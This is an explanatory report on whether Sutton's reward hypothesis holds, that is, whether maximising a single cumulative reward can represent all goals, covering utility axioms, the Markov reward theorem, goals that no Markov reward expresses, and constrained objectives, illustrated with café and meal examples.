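# The reward hypothesis: whether maximising a single reward is a good model of human goals and values

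## What does the reward hypothesis claim?

The reward hypothesis is the claim that having a goal of any kind amounts to seeking as much reward as possible over time. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can learn what to do by trying actions and receiving a number, called the reward, in response.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton posted the hypothesis on his website in 2004, but the idea behind it is older. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that learned from pleasure and pain signals, and from the late 1970s Sutton and Andrew Barto worked on programs that adapt their behaviour to maximise a special signal. Another computer scientist, Michael Littman, shares credit for the hypothesis. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), which Littman co-wrote, calls it "Sutton and Littman's reward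 hypothesis", and the lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) cite both Sutton's page and a 2017 lecture by Littman. The notes to Sutton and Barto's standard textbook also credit Littman with suggesting it.

In that textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) defend the hypothesis with examples but offer no proof. They concede that their framework may not represent every decision problem usefully, and one of their exercises asks students to look for clear exceptions. The hypothesis has since become a default assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

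### The wording

Sutton's sentence begins with "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to give each phrase an exact meaning. It defines a goal as a preference relation, which specifies which of two outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, is at least as good. An outcome here is a history, meaning the sequence of an agent's past observations and actions. Because the claim covers "all" goals, a single goal that no reward could express would be a counterexample.

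The hypothesis says that goals "can be well thought of" as maximising reward. Bowling and colleagues read this strictly. For any goal, there must be a reward that ranks policies (rules for what the agent does in each situation) exactly as the goal ranks them. Sutton's own remarks suggest a looser reading. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton asked what it takes for a system such as a thermostat to have a goal. He borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system that way. A single goal that no reward matches would refute the strict version. A defender of the looser version can reply that reward is still the most useful way to think about goals in general, a claim that is harder to refute but also less informative.

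The agent maximises "the expected value of the cumulative sum" of reward. "Expected value" means the average over possible results, each weighted by its probability. "Cumulative" means that rewards are added up over time, so an agent may do better by accepting a low reward now to get higher ones later.

The last phrase is "a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number. Sutton and Barto give the example of a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria that produces a useful chemical. The controller observes a list of sensor readings, and each of its actions sets both a target temperature and a target stirring rate, but its reward is one number, the rate at which the chemical is produced. "Received" means that the reward comes from outside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat reward this way even for animals, whose bodies presumably compute their rewards internally, because they hold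 that the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

### The loop and the return

An agent is whatever makes the choices, whether a program, an animal or a person. Its environment is everything that it cannot change arbitrarily. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and one step later it receives a reward and the next observation. Steps need not last a fixed time, and an action can be as small as setting the voltage on a motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school. In Sutton and Barto's examples of typical rewards, a robot learning to walk gets a number proportional to its forward motion, a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

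The sum of rewards over time is the return, and it usually counts later rewards for less. If R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on, the return G is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. For example, an agent that earns +1 at every step for ever has an infinite total, but its discounted return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

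### A walk to the café

Suppose a woman's home is three steps from a café. Each step costs her some effort, a reward of −1, and drinking the coffee brings +10. If she stays at home she receives 0 throughout. With γ = 0.9, the return from going is

−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + (0.729 × 10) = 4.58

which is more than 0, so a maximiser goes. With γ = 0.5 the return is −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 + (0.125 × 10) = −0.5, and a maximiser stays at home. The rewards are the same in both cases; only the weight on delay has changed.

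If she does not know whether the café is open, the choice depends on expected reward. At γ = 0.9 the walk subtracts 2.71 from her total discounted reward whether or not the café is open, and the coffee adds 7.29 if she gets it. Leaving aside the walk home, going is better than staying whenever the chance that the café is open is above 2.71/7.29, or about 37%.

A value function predicts the return from a given situation under a given policy. The value of a situation equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the situation that follows, so one can calculate values by working backwards from the reward, in this case the coffee.

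| Position | Next reward | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the café, about to drink | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| One step away | −1 | 8 | 4 |
| Two steps away | −1 | 6.2 | 1 |
| At home, three steps away | −1 | 4.58 | −0.5 |

These values assume that she keeps walking. If her policy were to turn back one step short of the door, she would have to take two steps home, and the value of that spot would be −1 − 0.9 = −1.9.

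One step from the café, the next reward is negative but the value is high. The philosopher Julia Haas (2023) gives a similar example in *The Evaluative Mind*. Drinking coffee at home may be worthwhile in itself, and grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but grinding has value because it is a necessary step in making the coffee. Designers who confuse reward with value can get behaviour they did not want. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them even if it loses the game as a result. A reward can also leave out something the designer cares about, such as speed. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot earns +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting. It shows no improvement because every escape earns the same return, however long it takes.

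### Pleasure, money and utility

In ordinary speech a reward is something pleasant, but in reinforcement learning it is a number. We need not suppose that a robot which earns +1 for each empty can it collects enjoys the work, because the formula for the return doesn't refer to feeling. Sutton and Haas discussed this distinction at a Schwartz Reisman Institute conference in Toronto on 22 June 2023. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's account of the session for the institute, illustrates it with an athlete who endures painful training to reach a goal. The example doesn't fully separate reward from pleasure, since one could equally count the pain as a negative reward now and the success as a larger reward later. According to Taha, Sutton and Haas differed on how closely reward and pleasure go together in living creatures.

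Reward need not be money, although both are single numbers. The designer of a trading program might set its reward equal to its profit, but that is one choice of reward among many. People buy coffee to drink, which they would not do if money were their only reward.

The economist's utility comes closest. In the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a utility is a number for a whole outcome, and a person with sufficiently orderly preferences prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. A reward belongs to a single step. Bowling and colleagues show how to get from one to the other: let the reward for a step be the change in utility that the step brings about,

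r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h is the history so far, t is the latest step, and h·t is the history with that step added. In the café example without discounting, the woman's utility stands at −3 when she arrives and at 7 once she has drunk the coffee, and the difference is the reward of 10. Adding up the differences gives back the utility of the whole outing. The catch is that a reward of this kind may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

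Utilities and rewards also differ in that adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome changes no choices, while adding a constant to every reward can. If each reward on the way to the café goes up by 2, again without discounting, every step earns +1 and the coffee earns 12. A detour of ten steps then returns 22, against 15 for the direct route, so the agent has a reason to take the longer route.

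The concepts still share a history. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats rewards, preferences and costs as different fields' tools for describing relative goodness. It traces them to Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and, before that, to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing a good or an evil together with its probability.

### Why the claim matters to its authors

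The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues combine this definition with the reward hypothesis, according to which every goal amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. If one accepts both, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. They add that it may even be necessary, because a system able to achieve every goal would have to be maximising reward at least implicitly.

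Sutton reasons along these lines. In a 2021 discussion published by AIhub, his interviewer asked whether an agent that tries to maximise reward in some general context will become generally intelligent. Sutton replied that this was "not unfair", then gave McCarthy's definition as the simpler account.

The argument is about a problem and leaves open whether anyone has a method for solving it. It also depends on what a goal is. Bowling and colleagues observe that if a goal were just a ranking of behaviours, an agent could achieve it with little computation by carrying out the top-ranked behaviour. They therefore rank histories instead, so the agent still has to work out which behaviour will bring about the better histories in an environment it may not understand. They also set aside the related "reward is enough" hypothesis of David Silver and colleagues, which concerns the abilities that make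 up intelligence, not the nature of goals.

### Three different claims

The Varsity's *Can artificial intelligence replicate human decision making* (2023) reports that the Toronto session opened with the question of whether the reward hypothesis is a good model for understanding human behaviour. Taha lists a second question, whether the hypothesis can or should guide normative decision-making by individuals and groups. Both questions go beyond what Sutton wrote in 2004, so this report distinguishes three claims. The modelling claim is that any goal can be represented as reward maximisation. The descriptive claim is that humans pursue their goals by maximising a reward. The normative claim is that people or groups ought to decide by maximising a reward.

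The different readings of the hypothesis are easy to confuse. The Varsity paraphrases Sutton's sentence as meaning that a desire to maximise reward drives all our goals, which is a descriptive claim about human motives. The term "reinforcement learning" adds to the confusion because its meaning varies by field. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it refers in artificial intelligence to a class of learning environments and algorithms, in cognitive science to the way animals and people learn to make choices, and in neuroscience to a particular network in the brain. Sutton also defends the descriptive claim, and told the Toronto audience that he saw no better alternative for discussing human motives. Haas went further, proposing that the mind continually evaluates its surroundings in terms of reward, though she was more reluctant than Sutton to base ethics on the idea.

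In the café example, one of these claims can be true while another is false. The woman's goal is to have coffee without a wasted walk, and the numbers above represent it, so the modelling claim holds for that goal. But suppose she sets out every morning from habit, and would keep doing so for a week after the café had closed for good. Then the descriptive claim is false of her, because she is not maximising anything. The normative claim could still be true, since perhaps she ought to weigh the chance that the café is closed.

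Suppose that she does maximise a reward, and that she has promised to meet a friend at the café. If the right thing is to keep the promise without weighing it against the effort of the walk, the descriptive claim is true of her but the normative claim is false. This doesn't affect the modelling claim, since a designer could write the promise into the reward as a large penalty for staying at home.

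The modelling claim can also fail on its own. Suppose a customer prefers coffee to tea, tea to cocoa, and cocoa to coffee. No reward can express these preferences, because the number for coffee would have to be larger than itself. If such preferences count as a goal, the modelling claim is false. The descriptive claim might still be true if no human has a goal of that kind, and the normative claim might still be true if anyone who has one ought to make their preferences consistent.

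The modelling claim and the descriptive claim are still connected. If people have a goal that no reward can express, they cannot be pursuing it by maximising a reward, so that goal would count against both claims.

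## What must a goal be like for a reward signal to express it?

The answer depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is just a behaviour that a designer wants from an agent, the modelling claim is almost trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give a recipe that works for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation. The designer pays the agent 1 whenever it takes the action that the desired policy prescribes, and −1 whenever it does anything else. If π* is the desired policy, s the situation and a the agent's action, the reward is

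r(s, a) = 1 if a = π*(s), and −1 otherwise

An agent that maximises this reward follows the desired policy exactly. However, the designer must know the right action in every situation before writing the reward, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

The recipe also ranks the other behaviours badly. Suppose a walker on a route to a café with ten turnings earns 1 for each correct turning and −1 for each wrong one. A walker who gets nine right and then turns into the path of a bus scores 8, while one who gets all ten wrong and ends up in a pleasant park scores −10. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which an agent has to reach a goal square and another square is on fire. A designer who specifies only the best route has not specified that walking into the fire is worse than standing still. Abel and colleagues conclude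 that an account of a task should let the designer rank the bad behaviours or outcomes as well as pick out the good ones.

### Goals as preferences over histories

Ranking outcomes requires a definition of an outcome. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, found problems with two obvious definitions. If an outcome is a record of what an agent did and what happened next, it can be unclear how to judge it. When a driver overtakes on a blind bend, meets nobody and gets home early, the record could be judged by the early arrival or by the collision that might have happened. If an outcome is a policy, the ranking depends on where the agent is, because a way of driving may be good in a city and bad on a mountain road.

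Pitis ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy. Bowling and colleagues rank gambles over histories, which assign each history a probability. In a given environment, a policy fixes how likely each history is, so the driver's gamble includes the collision as well as the early arrival. The goal does not refer to the environment. Wanting coffee is the same goal in a town full of cafés as in a town with none, and the town only limits what the person can get.

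Bowling and colleagues need a rule for comparing policies in activities that have no natural end. They treat each policy as a gamble over histories of n steps, and count one policy as at least as good as another if its gamble is at least as good for every n beyond some point. A spender may be better off than a saver for the first ten years, but if the saver is ahead at every later date, the saver's policy is better. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that under this rule the lead can switch between policies for a long time, as long as it eventually stops switching. If it never stops, neither policy counts as at least as good as the other.

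### Four axioms and what they yield

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility rests on four conditions, or axioms, that a ranking of gambles has to meet. Let A, B and C be any gambles.

Completeness requires that, for any A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both. A customer choosing between coffee and tea may prefer one or be equally happy with either. Completeness rules out a customer for whom neither drink is better and yet the two are not equally good. Philosophers who believe that some values are incomparable therefore reject this axiom.

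Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to cocoa must also prefer coffee to cocoa.

Under the independence axiom, A is at least as good as B exactly when a gamble with chance p of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as one with the same chance p of B, and otherwise C. Suppose a drinks machine has a 30% chance of breaking down and dispensing water whichever button the customer presses. A customer who prefers coffee to tea should still press the button for coffee. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh justify the axiom by imagining that the random outcome is already settled but nobody has seen it. If the machine has broken down, the customer's choice makes no difference, and if it works, she prefers coffee. Bowling and colleagues report that many people at first doubted independence,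 and certain cautious attitudes to risk violate it.

Continuity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then there is some probability p for which getting A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as B. Suppose someone who likes coffee best and cocoa least can choose between a cup of tea and a machine that gives coffee with probability p and cocoa otherwise. She uses the machine at p = 1 and takes the tea at p = 0, and continuity implies that she is indifferent at some p in between. The axiom is harder to accept when C is terrible. If C is death in a road accident, continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for the sake of getting coffee instead of tea. People seem to accept such a risk when they cross a busy road to get to a better café.

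A ranking of outcomes does not settle choices between gambles. If we know only that a customer prefers coffee to tea and tea to cocoa, we can't tell whether she would choose tea or an even chance of coffee or cocoa. We can tell if we also know her break-even point, the chance of coffee, with cocoa otherwise, at which she is indifferent between the gamble and tea. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to build a utility function from such points. Coffee, the best outcome, gets a utility of 1, and cocoa, the worst, gets 0. If her break-even point is 70%, tea gets 0.7. An even chance of coffee or cocoa has a utility of 0.5, so she chooses the tea, but an 80% chance of coffee has a utility of 0.8, so she chooses the gamble.

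Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this method works in general. A ranking satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u that assigns higher values to better gambles and assigns each gamble the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The ranking fixes u except for its zero and unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

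### A reward that needs the whole past

These four axioms are enough for one version of the hypothesis. A designer can set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility, as in the walk to the café. Maximising the expected sum of these rewards is then the same as maximising expected utility, and Bowling and colleagues say that this version of the reward hypothesis holds "trivially".

But such a reward may, again, depend on the whole history. An agent with two possible observations and two possible actions has only four kinds of step, but it has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories of ten steps. A designer might have to specify a different reward after each of them. In an example from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, an agent reaches a junction by one of two routes and then chooses between two exits. The four axioms allow it to prefer one exit if it came by the first route and the other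 if it came by the second. An agent with those preferences can't choose well unless it remembers which route it took.

A Markov reward avoids the problem because it depends only on the latest step. Abel and colleagues give several reasons for studying Markov rewards. Economists, biologists and psychologists usually think of a reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, such as the cost of a solar panel. Rewards that depend on long histories are hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Markov rewards are also the standard in reinforcement learning.

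### The fifth axiom

Pitis did early work on which goals a Markov reward can express. He imagined an agent that walks for ever along a cliff on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down a level but cannot climb back up. Pitis also assigned utilities to routes that include jumps, and showed that if the model has one state for each path, no reward with a single fixed discount factor fits all the utilities. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the routes with jumps give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

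Pitis saw nothing obviously irrational in the utilities, so he concluded that the usual model was too narrow. He used seven axioms to derive a discount factor that can vary with the state and action. This factor can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as rewards are still discounted over the long run.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result by adding a single axiom, memorylessness, to the original four. Under this axiom, if two gambles over the future start from the same state, adding the same past to both does not change the preference between them. The utility can then be written as a reward for the latest step plus a multiple of the utility of what follows. To remove the multiplier, leaving a plain sum of rewards, they need a stronger axiom called additivity, which also implies that an agent can optimise each part of a plan separately. They add a still stronger condition for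 activities such as chess, in which only the final position matters. Gymnastics fails that condition because the judges score how the gymnast performs the routine.

Bowling and colleagues generalise memorylessness and additivity in one axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It relies on a way to express how much better one thing is than another without giving either a numerical value. If coffee beats tea by exactly as much as cake beats toast, then a fair coin flip between coffee and toast is as good as one between tea and cake. A weighted coin can express that one difference is, say, 0.9 times as large as another.

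Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the gamble A with the step t put in front of it. Temporal γ-indifference requires that t·A beats t·B by γ(t) times as much as A beats B, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ from step to step. In terms of gambles, the following two must be equally good:

- a chance of 1/(1 + γ(t)) of t·A, and otherwise B
- a chance of 1/(1 + γ(t)) of t·B, and otherwise A

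When γ(t) = 1, both chances are one half. For example, a fair coin might decide whether a customer gets coffee or tea, with a queue for only one of the drinks. If γ(t) = 1 for the step of queuing, she doesn't care which drink has the queue. An impatient customer who prefers coffee would rather the queue were for tea, so that her coffee isn't delayed. For her, γ(t) is less than 1.

Under the axiom, adding the same step before two possible futures can shrink the difference in how good they are, or remove it if γ(t) = 0, but can never make the worse one preferable.

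### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking of gambles over histories satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if a Markov reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) exist for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here u is a utility that represents the ranking, h is any history that follows the step t, and an empty history has a utility of 0. The step stands in front of the history, so the formula works backwards from the future, as the value function did for the walk to the café. If the step costs an effort of −1, γ(t) is 0.9 and the continuation is worth 10, the whole is worth

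−1 + (0.9 × 10) = 8

This is the value that the walker had one step from the café, and calculating it needs no information about how she got there.

The same numbers also illustrate the axiom. If the café has no coffee, the continuation is worth 0, and the step and continuation together are worth −1. The good and bad continuations differ by 10 on their own and by 8 − (−1) = 9 with the step in front, which is 0.9 times as much.

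The proof is short. Define r(t) as the utility of the step t with nothing after it. By temporal γ-indifference, t followed by h beats t followed by nothing by γ(t) times as much as h beats nothing. In symbols,

u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)(u(h) − 0)

and moving r(t) to the other side gives the formula. The converse is just as quick. If the formula holds, subtracting u(t·B) from u(t·A) cancels r(t) and leaves γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)), which is what the axiom requires.

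The theorem also holds in reverse, which limits what designers can do. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* stresses that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not that is appropriate. A designer who thinks two of her aims are incomparable still ranks them when she writes down the reward.

The discount is also part of the goal. In the theorem, γ(t) comes from the preferences, although programmers often choose a discount factor for convenience. Using the same number below 1 at every step gives the usual discounted return, while a value of 0 at the end of a game makes everything after the game irrelevant. Requiring a single discount factor for all steps is a stronger condition, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to that case.

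*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom and keeps the others, with a fixed discount factor. The reward then becomes a list of rewards in order of priority, where a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied. Such a list could represent a person who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for a better drink.

Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that builds the reward from the preferences. It sorts single steps and pairs of identical steps from worst to best, and uses break-even gambles to give each a number. These numbers determine the discount. If one step of walking has a utility of −1 and two steps have a utility of −1.9, the second step adds −0.9, so γ(t) = 0.9. The amount of computation grows with the number of possible steps, but the algorithm never has to examine long histories. It assumes that the preferences satisfy the axioms.

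### Two goals that no Markov reward can express

Two years before this theorem, Abel and colleagues had found goals that no Markov reward can express. Their two main examples both have two states, left and right, and the agent can take action 1 or action 2 in either state. The goal is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if every acceptable policy has the same value and every other policy has a lower one.

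In one example, the agent starts in the left state and never reaches the right one. The only acceptable policy is to take action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right. No reward can make this policy better than taking action 2 in both states, because the agent's experience is identical under both policies.

Bowling and colleagues exclude this goal before they introduce their axioms. They assume that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce, and these two policies produce the same histories. One of Pitis's axioms has a similar effect, since it makes an agent indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that cannot arise. This seems reasonable for a robot but is less obviously right for people, who sometimes care about what they would do as well as what they actually do. A man may want to be the kind of friend who would lend money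 in a crisis, even if no crisis ever comes. Under Bowling and colleagues' definition, that is a goal only if the disposition affects what happens.

In the other example, the agent visits both states, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for actions 1 and 2 in the left state, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards for the same actions in the right state. Suppose the agent visits the two states equally often whatever it does, so each state has the same total weight w in the return. The four policies then have the following values.

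| Action on the left | Action on the right | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | w(x₁ + y₂) | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | w(x₂ + y₁) | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | w(x₁ + y₁) | No |
| 2 | 2 | w(x₂ + y₂) | No |

The values of the two "different action" policies add up to w(x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂), and so do the values of the two "same action" policies. If both "different action" policies were better than both "same action" policies, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no choice of rewards expresses the goal.

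The proof works even if the two states have unequal weights, as long as the agent's actions don't change those weights. Abel and colleagues add that no reward signal can express the goal whatever the discount factor, even if the designer can choose how the agent moves between the two states.

Some goals can be expressed under a less demanding standard, which Abel and colleagues call the "range" standard, where acceptable policies may differ in value. Suppose a designer accepts every policy except taking action 2 in both states. If the three acceptable policies all have the value v, then by the sums in the table the fourth must have the value v + v − v = v as well, so a reward can't separate it from the others. But if the acceptable policies may differ in value, the designer can set a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, which gives the unacceptable policy the lowest value. The range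 standard doesn't help with the "different action" goal, because the proof doesn't depend on the acceptable policies being equally good.

Similar goals arise in larger environments. In Abel and colleagues' summary of the work for DeepMind, a robot has to go all the way round a block in the middle of a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, but a Markov reward can't reflect that direction if the state records only the robot's position.

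To see how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each variation of the experiment. In nearly every variation, some sets had no matching reward, and the proportion with a match fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures extend beyond a few contrived examples. But random sets of policies may be very unlike human goals, and the experiment cannot show how often human goals have no matching reward.

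The same paper also gives an efficient procedure that, for any finite environment and any task of the types it considers, either finds a suitable Markov reward or establishes that none exists. It proves that for some tasks and some sets of environments, each environment has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in all of them.

### A taste for variety

Someone who wants to eat different dishes for lunch and dinner each day has a "different action" goal. She chooses pasta or curry for each meal and doesn't mind which comes first. Lunch and dinner are the two states, and pasta and curry are the two actions.

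Her preferences can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if she assigns a utility of 1 to a day with both dishes and 0 to a day with only one, and ranks gambles by their average utility. But they violate temporal γ-indifference, under which adding the same first step to two options can't reverse their order. She prefers curry for dinner after pasta for lunch, and pasta for dinner after curry for lunch, so she would have to prefer each dish to the other when dinner is considered by itself, which is impossible. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of Abel and colleagues' "different action" example to the same violation.

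Giving her a reward of 1 for pasta at lunch and 1 for curry at dinner would not solve this, because it rewards a particular menu that happens to be varied on an ordinary day. Suppose she learns in the morning that the kitchen will run out of curry before dinner. A person who wanted variety would have the curry at lunch, but the reward still favours pasta at lunch, so she eats pasta twice.

Including what she had for lunch in the description of the situation solves the problem. There are then three situations: lunch, dinner after pasta and dinner after curry. She gets a reward of 1 at dinner if she chooses the dish she did not have at lunch, and 0 otherwise. This reward depends only on the latest step, because that step now includes what she ate at lunch. She earns 1 on every varied day and 0 on any other day, and on the day when the curry runs out she maximises the reward by having curry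 for lunch. The proof from the table of policies no longer applies, because her choice at lunch now determines which dinner situation she faces.

Bowling and colleagues describe a repair of this sort for the original example, which Abel and co-authors proposed in 2022. Programmers can also build the memory into the reward with a reward machine, which has a few internal states that change as events occur and determine the reward. For the meals, the machine needs to record only whether lunch was pasta or curry. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares reward machines and 16 other ways of specifying an objective. Reward machines can express some tasks that temporal logic formulas cannot, and vice versa. Subramani and colleagues found no method that was both more expressive than all the rest and easy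 to optimise with current techniques.

Remembering the past can greatly increase the number of states an agent needs. A person who chooses from ten dishes and wants no dinner to recur within a week has to remember the last six dinners, and there are a million possible ordered lists of six dinners. Pitis gives a general method for determining how much an agent has to remember. Two histories count as the same internal state if they end in the same outward state and the agent would rank all future plans the same way after either one. The agent can forget anything that makes no difference to those rankings. Even so, it may need infinitely many internal states when there are only finitely many outward states.

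If memory is unlimited, requiring a reward to be Markov does not restrict the designer, who could include the entire history in the present state and so make any reward that depends on the history Markov. That is why Abel and colleagues take the states as given when they say that no Markov reward can express a task. Their results show that a reward for variety must depend on more than the current meal, not that no reward can express a taste for variety. Memory does not help with a customer whose preferences are circular, because such preferences give no utility from which to derive a reward.

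A reward can depend on events the agent doesn't remember, as long as someone else keeps track of them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's own goals, whose rewards it can compute from its own observations, from goals that a designer has for the agent. For example, a dietitian could keep a diary of a patient's meals and award points for variety, even if the patient forgot each meal immediately. The theorem still holds, but it applies to the dietitian's preferences and observations instead of the patient's.

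### Are goals preferences?

Suppose that a goal is a ranking of gambles over histories, and that a reward expresses the goal when it ranks policies in the same way. The theorem then shows that a Markov reward exists for exactly those goals that satisfy the five axioms. One can accept the proof and still reject an axiom or this account of goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes Bowling and colleagues' assumptions about goals and policies as "semantic axioms", and suggests that other ways of connecting rewards with preferences deserve study. For instance, a different rule for comparing endless histories could change which policy counts as better.

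The most important of these assumptions is that goals are preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* describes preferences as "just another language" for characterising goals, and says there are probably others. A rule such as "never enter the building after midnight" is a kind of goal, but it only divides histories into those that comply and those that do not. It does not rank the histories within each group or specify how a small chance of breaking the rule compares with a large benefit.

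Many everyday goals are similarly incomplete. A woman who wants coffee may have no view about whether a 30% chance of coffee after a ten-minute wait is better than a cup of tea now. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that one can usually turn other kinds of goals into preferences, but in more than one way. If she ranks the gambles by a fixed value for coffee and a fixed penalty for each minute of waiting, a Markov reward can express her preferences. If she also wants a different café each time, the reward must depend on where she has already been. If she insists that some of the comparisons have no answer, completeness fails and no reward can express her preferences. All three cases are compatible with wanting coffee, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a reward expresses her goal until someone has filled in the missing preferences.

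## Which ordinary goals fail those conditions, and can they be repaired?

People often want as much of one thing as possible within a limit on another. They also want to avoid risk, to put one aim strictly before the rest, and to keep their options open. All four kinds of goal cause trouble for the reward hypothesis, but whether a goal can be repaired depends on which condition it violates. If it violates only temporal γ-indifference, an agent that remembers more can still pursue it by maximising a reward. Extra memory doesn't help with a goal that violates one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because no utility function represents it.

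### Staying within a limit

Suppose a café owner wants as much profit as possible, provided the expected noise stays within a limit agreed with her neighbours. Let r₁ be her profit for an evening and r₂ the amount by which the noise falls below the limit, so she needs an expected r₂ of at least 0.

| Plan for the evening | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open as usual | 1 | 0 | Yes |
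| B: hire a band | 3 | −1 | No |
| C: stay closed | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

A is preferred to B because B breaks the limit. By the independence axiom, an even chance of A or C should then be preferred to an even chance of B or C. But both gambles keep to the limit, and the gamble with B earns three times as much, so it is preferred and independence fails. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, presented constrained problems as a difficulty for the hypothesis, and Bowling and colleagues used a slightly more complicated example to trace the difficulty to the axioms.

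Continuity fails as well. Let D be an evening with no profit and noise exactly at the limit. A beats D, and D beats B, so some gamble between A and B should be exactly as good as D. But any chance of B, however small, pushes the expected noise over the limit and makes the gamble worse than D, while A for certain is better than D. (Bowling and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although the example they print compares the wrong pair of gambles.)

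Penalising noise by rewarding the owner with r₁ plus a weight times r₂ doesn't repair this goal. No weight makes a coin flip between hiring the band and staying closed her only best policy, because the expected reward of a coin flip is the average of its two results and can't exceed both. At a weight of 1, she hires the band every night, and at a weight of 2, she never opens. At 1.5, the band, the closed café and the coin flip all score 1.5, so the reward doesn't favour the coin flip over a band every night. Szepesvári points out that, in general, the best policy for a constrained problem may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary reward problem with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that does not. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, as Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations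 of Markovian Rewards*.

The penalty on the limited quantity can also change while the agent learns. In the method Szepesvári describes, it rises when the current policy breaks the limit and falls when the policy is within it. The penalty has to adjust much faster than the policy. He notes that nearly all published algorithms of this type do the opposite, and in his simulation with one state and two actions, this made the policy swing between its extremes without settling. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021) treats a wider class of goals, including constrained ones, as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other sets the reward. In both methods the agent always maximises a single reward, but that reward keeps changing, and no fixed reward expresses the goal.

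Randomising also has a drawback. Szepesvári points out that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a self-driving car that decides by rolling dice. If the café owner refuses to toss coins, the best she can do within the limit is to open as usual and earn 1 instead of 1.5. Even checking whether any policy without randomisation meets all the limits is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

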